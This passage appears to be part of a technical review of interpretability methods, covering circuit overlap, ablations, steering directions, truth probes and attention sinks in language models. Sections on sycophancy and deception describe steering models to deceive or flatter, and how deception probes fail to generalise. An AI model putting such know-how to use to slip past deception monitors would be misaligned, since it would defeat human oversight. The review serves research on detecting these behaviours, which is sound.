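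Brain imaging suggests that a set of regions called the language network responds to language but not to arithmetic, music, computer code or reasoning about other people's beliefs, though some neuroscientists dispute this. Mahowald and colleagues drew on the imaging evidence to distinguish formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation). They suggested that language models might become better at functional tasks if the models separated the two as the brain does. Such a separation could also develop in training without anyone designing it.

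Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, looked for this separation in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The five formal tasks were:

- making a verb agree with its subject
- choosing a pronoun of the right gender
- preferring "never" where the grammar doesn't allow "ever"
- naming a category ("Roses are a type of")
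- giving the singular or plural of an invented word ("one trult, two trults")

The functional tasks were indirect object identification, naming an object's colour, tracking which box contains which item, completing a range of years, and matching countries with their capitals. For each task, the team used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. On average, these circuits contained between 0.4% and 4.75% of a model's edges.

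If models have a unified language network, circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another but very little with circuits for functional tasks. Each formal circuit should also work fairly well on other formal tasks. The table gives median results. The figures for cross-task faithfulness come from a preprint of the study by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025).

| Tasks compared | Overlap (Jaccard index of edges) | Cross-task faithfulness |
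|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The overlap results give little support for a unified network, because two formal circuits overlapped hardly more than a formal and a functional one. The measure did detect similarities between closely related tasks. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country of a capital had an overlap index of 0.43, and those for names, colours and boxes averaged 0.27.

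Functional tasks also involve reading sentences, which might explain why their circuits overlapped with those for formal tasks at all. To test this, Hanna and colleagues rewrote the functional tasks without ordinary language and ran them on Llama-3 8B. For example, "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" became "1842 < 18". The overlap remained low but didn't disappear.

Much of the remaining overlap came from MLP blocks. According to the preprint, every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, and most of the edges common to every circuit connected two MLP blocks. Leaving out these common edges at least halved the size of the circuits but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

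Cross-task faithfulness gave more support for a separation between formal and functional tasks. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits worked on them, all five formal tasks fell into one group, with no functional tasks among them. The pattern was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons.

But a median of 0.11 means that a typical formal circuit preserves only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. The circuits are far from interchangeable, so the grouping shows only which tasks are more alike than others. A circuit could also contain most of what another task needs and still score close to zero because it lacks one essential edge. Cross-task faithfulness also tests only whether a circuit is sufficient for another task, whereas a double dissociation would require showing that functional tasks survive when the formal circuits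 are removed, and that formal tasks survive when the functional circuits are removed.

The published version concludes that no single region is needed for all formal tasks. Models may have a broad pool of mechanisms that formal tasks share, and some of the tasks may be solvable by several different circuits from that pool. The preprint said more cautiously that shared mechanisms *may* exist. Such a pool would explain how circuits with few edges in common can partly perform each other's tasks, as the circuits for copying common and rare words did almost perfectly.

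### Do accuracy and confidence fail together?

Language models contain information about how likely they are to answer a question correctly. This information could come from the process that finds the answer or from a separate process that checks it. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two possibilities in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on questions that require factual recall.

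They measured confidence with a probe. For each question, they ran the model 32 times and recorded how often it was right. They then trained a simple classifier to predict this proportion from the model's last-layer activations at the end of the question. If accuracy and confidence have the same source, an intervention that changes one should change the other by a corresponding amount. They tested this in three ways:

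1. **Restoring activations.** They set the embeddings of the question's subject to zero, so that the model couldn't tell what the question was about, and then restored the activation at one location from an intact run. If this recovered half of the lost probability of the right answer, it should also have recovered half of the lost confidence. This prediction beat chance for 403 of 414 combinations of model and question, and usually explained more than 60% of the variance.
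2. **Removing one layer at a time.** They set the output of one attention or MLP layer to zero and predicted that accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's output changed. This beat chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median share of variance explained was only 33%.
3. **Removing random sets of layers.** In each of 2,000 trials, every attention and MLP layer had a 20% chance of removal. A linear regression then estimated how much each layer contributed to accuracy and to confidence. The two sets of estimates were more closely related than chance in 31 of 32 combinations, although one explained only 6% to 53% of the variance in the other.

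To find out how much agreement chance would produce, the team shuffled the results among attention layers and, separately, among MLP layers. Because the two types were shuffled separately, the observed agreement can't come merely from one type mattering more than the other.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that answers and confidence come largely, but not entirely, from the same components. Their ablation results are compatible with considerable differences, and they found some. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the activation for "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the right answer, "Google", even less likely than in the damaged run. They suspect the cause is a component that stops the model from copying words out of the question, like the negative mover heads in the name task. In other cases, the attention heads that carried the answer to the end of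 the prompt were in different layers from those that carried the confidence.

Teplica and colleagues' way of measuring confidence also biases their results towards finding a shared source. The probe reads the last layer, where the answer is largely determined, so it may mainly detect how strongly the model favours that answer. When the model was confidently wrong, the probe sometimes seemed to track the wrong answer. The confidence that a model expresses in words could have another source, and they suggest studying it in the same way. Because the ablation tests remove whole layers, they also can't distinguish two circuits that use different neurons in the same layers.

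### Ablations that damage everything

Teplica and colleagues note that setting an early or late MLP layer to zero sometimes leaves a model barely able to produce coherent language. Such an ablation changes both accuracy and confidence, even if the two have separate mechanisms. Comparing the results with shuffled layers doesn't rule this out, because a few layers with large effects on everything would be enough to make the real results agree better than the shuffled ones. The restoration experiment is less vulnerable, since it measures whether restoring information about one subject brings back the answer.

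A similar problem affects an earlier claim to have found a language network inside language models. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and found that setting those activations to zero harmed the model. Hanna and colleagues object that this method tends to select outlier neurons, whose activations can be up to 20 times larger than those of other neurons in the same layer. Storing the values of such neurons imprecisely can be enough to ruin a model's performance, so the harm doesn't show that the neurons have anything special to do with language.

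Measuring an unrelated third behaviour controls for general damage, as with network 2 in the earlier worked example. This behaviour should be about as difficult as A and B, because an easy one can survive such damage just as B survived the removal of X.

Researchers can also compare the result with random ablations of the same size, remove less of the network at a time, or replace activations with values from another prompt instead of zero. Real activations are rarely zero, so zeroing them can put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use. Smaller ablations help reveal dissociations, because damage that reduces performance on both behaviours to chance hides any difference between them.

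### Ablations that other components make up for

An ablation can also understate what a component normally contributes. Plaut and Shallice describe an early network that used 20 intermediate units to learn the meanings of 20 short words. When researchers removed one of these units, the network got only 1.4% of its responses wrong, because the knowledge was spread over many units. In a transformer, later components read the residual stream after the ablation, so they can compensate for the loss, as the backup heads mentioned earlier do. A head that normally suppresses the answer may also have less to suppress, which cancels part of the loss.

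Compensation can make a shared mechanism look like a dissociation. Suppose behaviours A and B both depend on component X, which adds 4 to the margin between the right answer and the wrong one. Each behaviour starts with a margin of 3. When X is missing, a backup component adds 3 to the margin for A but does nothing for B. Removing X then changes the margin from 3 to 2 for A and from 3 to −1 for B. A survives and B fails, although X normally contributes equally to both.

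One control is to remove X while holding the backup at its activation from the intact run. The backup then cannot respond, and the margin for A also falls to −1. Researchers should freeze only the suspected backup, because freezing every later component also blocks the normal effects of X that pass through those components, and they may then underestimate how much X matters.

If researchers don't know which component is the backup, they can remove components in combination. In this example, removing X alone lowers the margin for A by 1, removing the backup alone has no effect, and removing both lowers the margin by 4. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects indicates that one component can compensate for the loss of the other.

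Teplica and colleagues removed random sets of layers because large models often withstand the loss of a single layer. If each component in the example had a 20% chance of being removed, the backup would be missing in a fifth of the trials. Removing X would then change the margin for A by an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. This is closer to X's true contribution of 4 than the 1 found by removing X alone, but still well short.

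Removing more components also increases general damage. Each trial removed, on average, about 13 of Llama 2 7B's 64 attention and MLP layers (32 of each). An unrelated third behaviour is therefore even more important as a control when an experiment removes many components to overcome compensation.

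## What does a shared direction in activation space show?

Flattery and lying rarely have a single correct next word, so it is hard to find circuits for them with the methods used for copying or arithmetic. Researchers usually look instead for a direction in activation space that is associated with the behaviour. If two behaviours have similar directions, they may share a mechanism, but the directions may also be similar because the examples used to find them share something irrelevant.

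### How researchers extract, compare and test a direction

The usual method, difference in means, starts from examples with a property and examples without it. Researchers run the model on all of them, record the activation at the same layer and position in the text, and subtract one average from the other:

w = mean activation with the property − mean activation without it

Unlike the subspaces that DAS learns, w needs no training. Anything equally common in both sets of examples cancels out, so if all the responses are polite, politeness contributes nothing to w. The averages need enough examples to be stable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from small samples with vectors from 500 pairs of examples. On most of the 36 datasets, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500.

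The cosine measures how closely two directions align, whatever their lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

Researchers test a direction by changing activations while the model runs. In the formulas below, h is an activation, α sets the strength of the change, and u is w scaled to length 1.

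- Adding the direction (steering): new activation = h + αw
- Removing the direction: new activation = h − (h · u)u

According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), the claim that one direction controls a behaviour requires evidence that adding the direction induces the behaviour and that removing the direction suppresses it. Removal differs from steering with a negative α. If an activation has no component along w, removal leaves it unchanged, but subtraction gives it a negative component that it might never have in normal use.

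To compare two behaviours, researchers intervene with the direction for one and measure the effect on both. They should look at individual prompts as well as the average. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering had the intended effect on average but moved 29–43% of the samples the opposite way.

### Why a high cosine can mislead

Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.8 is about 50 standard deviations from zero, so chance can't explain it, but something other than a shared mechanism still could.

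Suppose a researcher extracts a direction for flattery and another for lying, and that in both datasets the responses with the behaviour are also more informal. The directions might be

flattery = (2, 1, 0), lying = (2, 0, 1)

where the first number stands for informality and the others for the behaviours themselves. Each vector has a length of √5, and their product is 4, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. Without informality, the cosine would be 0. A probe trained to detect flattery could also detect lying here, simply by detecting informality.

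*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) extracted directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from using the same speakers for both. To remove this effect, the study extracted one direction from half of the speakers and the other from the remaining half. It also compared each emotion with itself in this way, which shows what cosine to expect when both directions represent the same emotion. Anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, so the two emotions were almost as similar as the data could show, even though 0.60 is well below the maximum of 1.

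### Why a low cosine can mislead

Two directions can also share a component and still be orthogonal. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same first entry, but their second entries are opposite, so the products of their entries cancel and their cosine is 0.

Unrelated directions can have similar effects. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) produced steering vectors for an author's style by two methods. Both kinds imitated the style about equally well, although their average cosine similarity was between −0.03 and −0.05. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that steering along geometrically distinct refusal directions had broadly similar effects.

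One possible reason is that later layers turn different inputs into the same output. Orthogonal directions can also interact in those layers. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), removing one refusal direction changed how strongly later activations aligned with a second, orthogonal one.

### Is sycophancy one behaviour?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) distinguished three behaviours: agreeing with a user's error, agreeing with a correct claim (genuine agreement), and praising the user. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that answers "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" is both agreeing with an error and praising the user.

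They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, and kept only questions the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They varied whether the user's claim was right independently of whether the response contained praise. For each behaviour, they took the average activation of the examples with that behaviour and subtracted the average activation of all other examples.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with errors and for genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

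They then steered three models. The table gives the change, in percentage points averaged over all layers, in the behaviour they targeted and in whichever of the other two behaviours changed more.

| Model | Direction | Change in target behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreeing with errors | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
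| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agreeing with errors | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Agreeing with errors | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These figures are weak evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, the model already agreed with every correct claim and almost never with a wrong one, so the team steered to increase agreement with errors and to decrease genuine agreement. A single "agree with the user" direction would have given the same results, because adding it could increase only agreement with errors, and subtracting it could decrease only genuine agreement.

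The evidence about praise is better because agreement with errors started near zero, so it had room to rise. Adding the praise direction hardly raised it in the Qwen models.

A harder set of questions about common misconceptions left more room for change, because Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers before steering. Steering along the direction for agreeing with errors changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. In long conversations where users kept pressing a false assumption, the direction for agreeing with errors made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the direction for genuine agreement. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more reversals). The two kinds of agreement therefore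 seem to be partly separate.

The cosines fit this conclusion too. Suppose the model represents both whether it agrees and whether the user's claim is true. With balanced examples, genuine agreement then has the direction (1, 1) and agreeing with errors has (1, −1), which gives a cosine of 0. In early layers that don't yet represent whether the claim is true, both directions are (1, 0) and the cosine is 1. So the behaviours may still share an agreement signal after the cosine falls from 0.99 to 0.07, and differ only in whether the claim is true.

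Earlier researchers treated "sycophancy" as one behaviour and steered it successfully. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction extracted from mixed examples overlaps with the directions for each behaviour, so steering along it can change several behaviours at once.

### The answer can differ between models

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided sycophantic agreement in another way. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim, then gives in when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it abandons a neutral position and endorses the user's opinion. The researchers balanced the length of sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations and used the same set of objections for both kinds. These controls remove some of the irrelevant features that two directions might share.

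They measured their probes' accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random sycophantic example a higher score than a random non-sycophantic one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual sycophancy, factual probe | 0.98 | 0.91 |
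| Factual sycophancy, opinion probe | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Opinion sycophancy, opinion probe | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion sycophancy, factual probe | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The steering results were consistent with these. In Gemma, each direction worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama, the factual direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, while the opinion direction changed it by only 11. The opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual direction changed it by only 19. Applying both directions to Llama with separate strengths reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction. So two behaviours can be closely related in one model and largely separate in another, and a result from one model family shouldn't be assumed to hold for language models in general.

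### Why early truth probes failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by two directions. They approximated the activation at the end of a statement as

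activation ≈ topic average + τG + τpP

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction. P also separates true statements from false ones, but with opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish G from P, because p is always 1, so it learns their sum, G + P. If G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 1), the probe learns (1, 1). A true negated statement has the activation (1, −1) relative to the topic average, and a false one has (−1, 1). The probe gives both a score of 0, so it does no better than chance. If P were twice as long, the probe would learn (1, 2) and misclassify every negated statement, with scores of −3 for true ones and 3 for false ones.

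Bürger and colleagues fitted G and P to statements on six topics, in affirmative and negated form. In LLaMA3-8B, G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fitting, P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. G also separated true from false for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for German translations. A classifier based on G distinguished 49 lies from 55 honest answers in role-playing scenarios with 94% accuracy. But they didn't intervene on either direction, so their results don't show whether the models use them.

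In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), the balance between the two directions depended on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and G for about 10%. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4–10 classified negated statements almost entirely the wrong way round, as the example above predicts. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied in LLaMA3-8B, each direction accounted for about 33%. By the middle of the network, G was dominant and the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how it represents truth.

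### Do truth directions carry over to other kinds of falsehood?

Even in the later layers, the probes did not always generalise. Poulis and colleagues tested them on statements about lists of five cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. The wording was almost the same, but a model can judge a list of two without counting. The truth direction also changed with the instructions. When the model was asked whether a simple fact was correct, the direction was almost orthogonal to the one found without the question.

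A related question is whether a model has one direction for the correctness of its own answers. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven sets of questions. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5. Probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and questions on biology or mathematics. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found no cosine above 0.31 between the directions for three types of task in any of five models.

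*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a general direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes did little better than chance (about 0.55) on two further sets. In one, the model changed its answer to match the user's. In the other, the prompt asked for dishonest statements, so a true statement counted as the lie. But a probe trained on all the sets together worked well on every one.

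The success of this joint probe is weaker evidence for a common variable than it seems. Suppose that true and false statements differ only in the first coordinate for one topic and only in the second for another. A probe with the direction (1, 1) separates true from false perfectly in both topics, although they share no variable. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes.

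Steering also gave evidence against the model using a general truth direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues measured how steering changed the odds of a right answer over a wrong one on factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth improved the odds, by about 5% on average, whereas the general direction reduced them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the factual test favoured directions extracted from factual statements. Still, the general direction predicted truth well without improving the answers. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may combine several specific directions, and that only those affect what the model says.

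They also tested when cosines predict transfer. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, while a version weighted by how much the activations vary explained 98%:

weighted cosine = (v · Σw) / √((v · Σv) × (w · Σw))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, the probes' weighted cosine is 91/109, or about 0.83. The probes differ only in their weight on the second coordinate, which varies much less than the first, so they give most examples similar scores. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it is a good guide to transfer but adds little independent evidence of a shared mechanism.

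A probe can also transfer for an irrelevant reason. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history perfectly, but according to the study, it may have learned the template that all the lies followed. Where templates differ, one probe may not be enough. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a universal deception probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by up to 0.108.

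### All three tests on one pair of behaviours

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared directions, probes and steering in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. The model could deceive by fabrication (stating something false) or by omission.

Directions extracted from the responses had cosines of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception was 98% accurate on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception was 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for one trained on spontaneous deception.

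The table shows how steering changed the average deception score, which another model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Type of deception | No steering | Own direction added | Other setting's direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 45.9 | 84.8 |
| Incentive to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 87.8 | 75.5 |
| Instruction to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
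| Instruction to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Subtracting the directions reduced deception in both settings. When Luikham subtracted the instructed direction, 97% of the spontaneous fabrications became honest, compared with 35% for random directions. However, the number of fabrications was small.

The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, not from the responses. At that token, the cosines between the two settings' directions were only 0.05 and 0.01 in the layer Luikham reports, which is slightly later than the layers used for steering. The directions therefore didn't need to be similar for one to affect the other behaviour. In the instructed setting, the direction at the end of the prompt may mostly represent the instruction to deceive. Adding it would then work much like adding the instruction, and subtracting it like telling the model to be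 honest. Both would change spontaneous deception even if it normally arises in some other way.

### From a direction to a mechanism

Similar directions, successful prediction and an effect on both behaviours each support a different claim. Each claim is stronger than the one before, but the deception experiment shows that a later claim can hold without an earlier one.

| Result | Claim it supports | Other possible explanations |
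|---|---|---|
| The directions have a high cosine | The two contrasts have a component in common | Both sets of examples share an irrelevant difference |
| A probe for one behaviour detects the other | The common component distinguishes cases of both behaviours | The probe detects a template or style, or the model doesn't use the information |
| Intervening with one direction changes both behaviours | The model's later processing can link this direction to both | The change activates an unused pathway, acts like an instruction or causes general damage |

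The same limits apply to the disputed claim that models misaligned by different training data share a "misalignment direction".

Even the third result doesn't identify the components that write the direction or read it. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each component contributes to the activation along a direction u:

h · u = (token's own vector) · u + sum of (each component's output · u)

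If the same heads and MLP blocks contribute most during both behaviours, the behaviours probably share the components that write the direction. Ablating those components can test this. Finding the components that read the direction requires path patching along u, one later component at a time. For example, instructed and spontaneous deception could use different heads to write the same signal, which the same later components then turn into a false answer. Repairing the heads that respond to instructions would then leave spontaneous deception unchanged, whereas repairing the later components would affect both.

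## Do attention sinks and compressed middle layers have one cause?

Researchers first described and explained attention sinks and compression valleys, two regularities inside transformers, separately. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argued that both come from a third regularity, massive activations. All three are visible in a network's activations but not in its answers, though they can be tested in the same kinds of ways as behaviours that do show in its answers. Researchers have also retrained one model with several architectures to see which of the phenomena still appear.

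### Three phenomena in the middle layers

An attention sink is a token that many heads attend to even though it carries little information. It is usually the first token of the text. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when there is nothing useful to copy. According to a common explanation, attending to the sink lets such a head do this harmlessly. The sink's value vector, which holds the information a head would copy from it, is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano's team counted a head as having a sink if the first token received at least 30% of its attention on average. The sink rate is the share of heads in a layer that meet this threshold.

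Massive activations are extremely large values in the residual stream, often thousands of times the typical size. They occur at very few tokens, usually the same first token, and in very few channels (entries of the vector).

A compression valley is a range of middle layers in which the tokens' vectors seem to collapse into a few dimensions. To measure this, researchers stack the vectors from one layer into a matrix with one row per token. The squared singular values of the matrix, σ1², σ2² and so on, show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the most important. If pj is the share that belongs to direction j, the entropy is

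H = −Σ pj log2 pj

The entropy is 0 bits if all the vectors lie along one line, and log2 100, or 6.6 bits, if they spread evenly over 100 directions.

### The same layers and the same stage of training

In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found all three phenomena in the same layers. In the layers where the first token's vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, the entropy fell below 0.5 bits and the sink rate rose to nearly 1. Within each model, this happened at the same layer for every prompt, such as layer 5 in Pythia-410M.

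They also correlated the changes from one layer to the next. Growth in the first token's length was linked much more strongly to compression than to sinks. Its correlation with the change in entropy was −0.9, while its correlation with the change in the sink rate one layer later was only 0.58.

In three Pythia models, all three phenomena had appeared by about step 1,000 of training. The only earlier checkpoint was step 1, so they could have formed hundreds of steps apart. Even simultaneous appearance would be weak evidence of a shared cause, because induction heads also form at about the same time.

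### Why one long vector lowers the entropy

The link to compression is tight because it is a mathematical necessity. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction, so α is between 0 and 1. Then

σ1² ≥ M + αR

The largest squared singular value is the most squared length that any single direction can capture. The first token's direction captures all of M and, by definition, αR of the rest, so the largest squared singular value is at least M + αR.

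Dividing by the total, M + R, gives a minimum for the share of the most important direction. With c = M/R, this minimum is

p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

The entropy is highest if the remaining share, 1 − p, spreads evenly over all the other directions. If the matrix has rank r, which means that its rows span r dimensions, the entropy can therefore be at most

H ≤ −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) + (1 − p) log2(r − 1)

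Suppose c = 9, α = 0 and r = 100. A text of 100 tokens comes close to this if the first vector is 30 times as long as each of the others, since 30²/99 is about 9. Then p = 0.9, and the three terms are 0.14, 0.33 and 0.66, so the entropy is at most about 1.1 bits, compared with a maximum of 6.6. If c were 999, the limit would be about 0.02 bits. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to the limit, so the first token accounted for nearly all of the compression.

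Low entropy for the whole matrix doesn't imply that the model has discarded information about the rest of the text. In the example, the other 99 vectors could all be perpendicular to one another, in which case their entropy without the first row would be 6.6 bits.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that probes were most accurate 25–75% of the way through the network, and suggested that compression helps by discarding irrelevant detail. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that entropy dips in the middle layers, but reports weak semantic performance near the lowest point, where the representations depended most on which words a text contained. Texts with different meanings separated cleanly only in later layers, after the entropy had begun to rise.

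### Removing the massive activations

Nothing in the theorem says that a long vector must attract attention, so the link to sinks needs experimental evidence. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what one or more MLP blocks add to the first token, in the layers where massive activations arise, and left everything else in place. In LLaMA3 8B, it was enough to do this in the first layer:

| Measure in the middle layers | Intact model | MLP contribution removed |
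|---|---|---|
| Length of the first token's vector | At least 100 times that of other tokens | Within a factor of 2 of other tokens |
| Entropy | 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |
| Sink rate | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |

One intervention eliminated the sinks and much of the compression. By the tests in the earlier sections, this is good evidence that the two have a common cause in LLaMA3 8B, but it isn't evidence that either causes the other.

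The results varied between models. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and removing any one stage only partly reversed the compression. In some models, the compression disappeared but the sinks remained. Capping the size of the massive activations in Pythia-410M raised entropy and generally weakened sinks, though the effect on sinks was less regular than the effect on entropy.

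Gemma 7B produces the same imbalance in another way. Its vectors all start long, and early layers shorten every vector except the first token's. The theorem also covers this case, because c depends only on how long the first token's vector is relative to the others.

### How normalisation turns a massive activation into a sink

It is not obvious why a massive activation should attract attention. In most current language models, each block first normalises its input (an arrangement called pre-norm), so attention heads never receive the enormous values themselves. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models:

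1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same fixed calculation to it in every prompt. This moves its activation towards a particular direction. In seven models, at least 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. Full stops and newlines can develop them elsewhere, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.
2. An early MLP block reacts strongly to this direction. In a few channels, its output grows with the square of the activation's component along the direction, so twice the component gives four times the output. All of these channels react to nearly the same direction, so they jump together and keep almost fixed ratios to one another.
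3. The values stay in the residual stream, because later blocks add 100 to 1,000 times less to these channels. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.
4. In between, every attention layer normalises the token's vector before using it. The enormous channels dominate its length, so normalisation shrinks all the other channels almost to zero.
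5. Each head computes the token's key from this normalised vector, so the key is nearly the same in every prompt. If the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than they match one another's keys, the head has a sink. In other heads, the queries match ordinary keys better and no sink forms.

The fourth step is easiest to see with numbers. The usual normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its number of channels (√d). Learned scaling factors are left out here. With four channels, it gives the following results for two tokens with massive activations and one ordinary token:

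| Vector in the residual stream | After normalisation |
|---|---|
| (1000, −500, 2, 1) | (1.79, −0.89, 0.00, 0.00) |
| (1000, −500, −1, 3) | (1.79, −0.89, 0.00, 0.01) |
| (1, −0.5, 2, 1) | (0.8, −0.4, 1.6, 0.8) |

The first two tokens differ in their last two channels, but after normalisation they are almost identical, so a head can learn one fixed key to use as a default. Once the massive channels dominate, making them larger barely changes the normalised vector.

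### Retraining the model with other designs

If sinks depend on massive activations for a fixed key, one might expect them to disappear in any model without massive activations. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then repeating this with one change to the design or training. They recorded the largest activation (which they call the spike), the sink ratio (a measure of how many heads have a sink), and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better).

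| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation with QK norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

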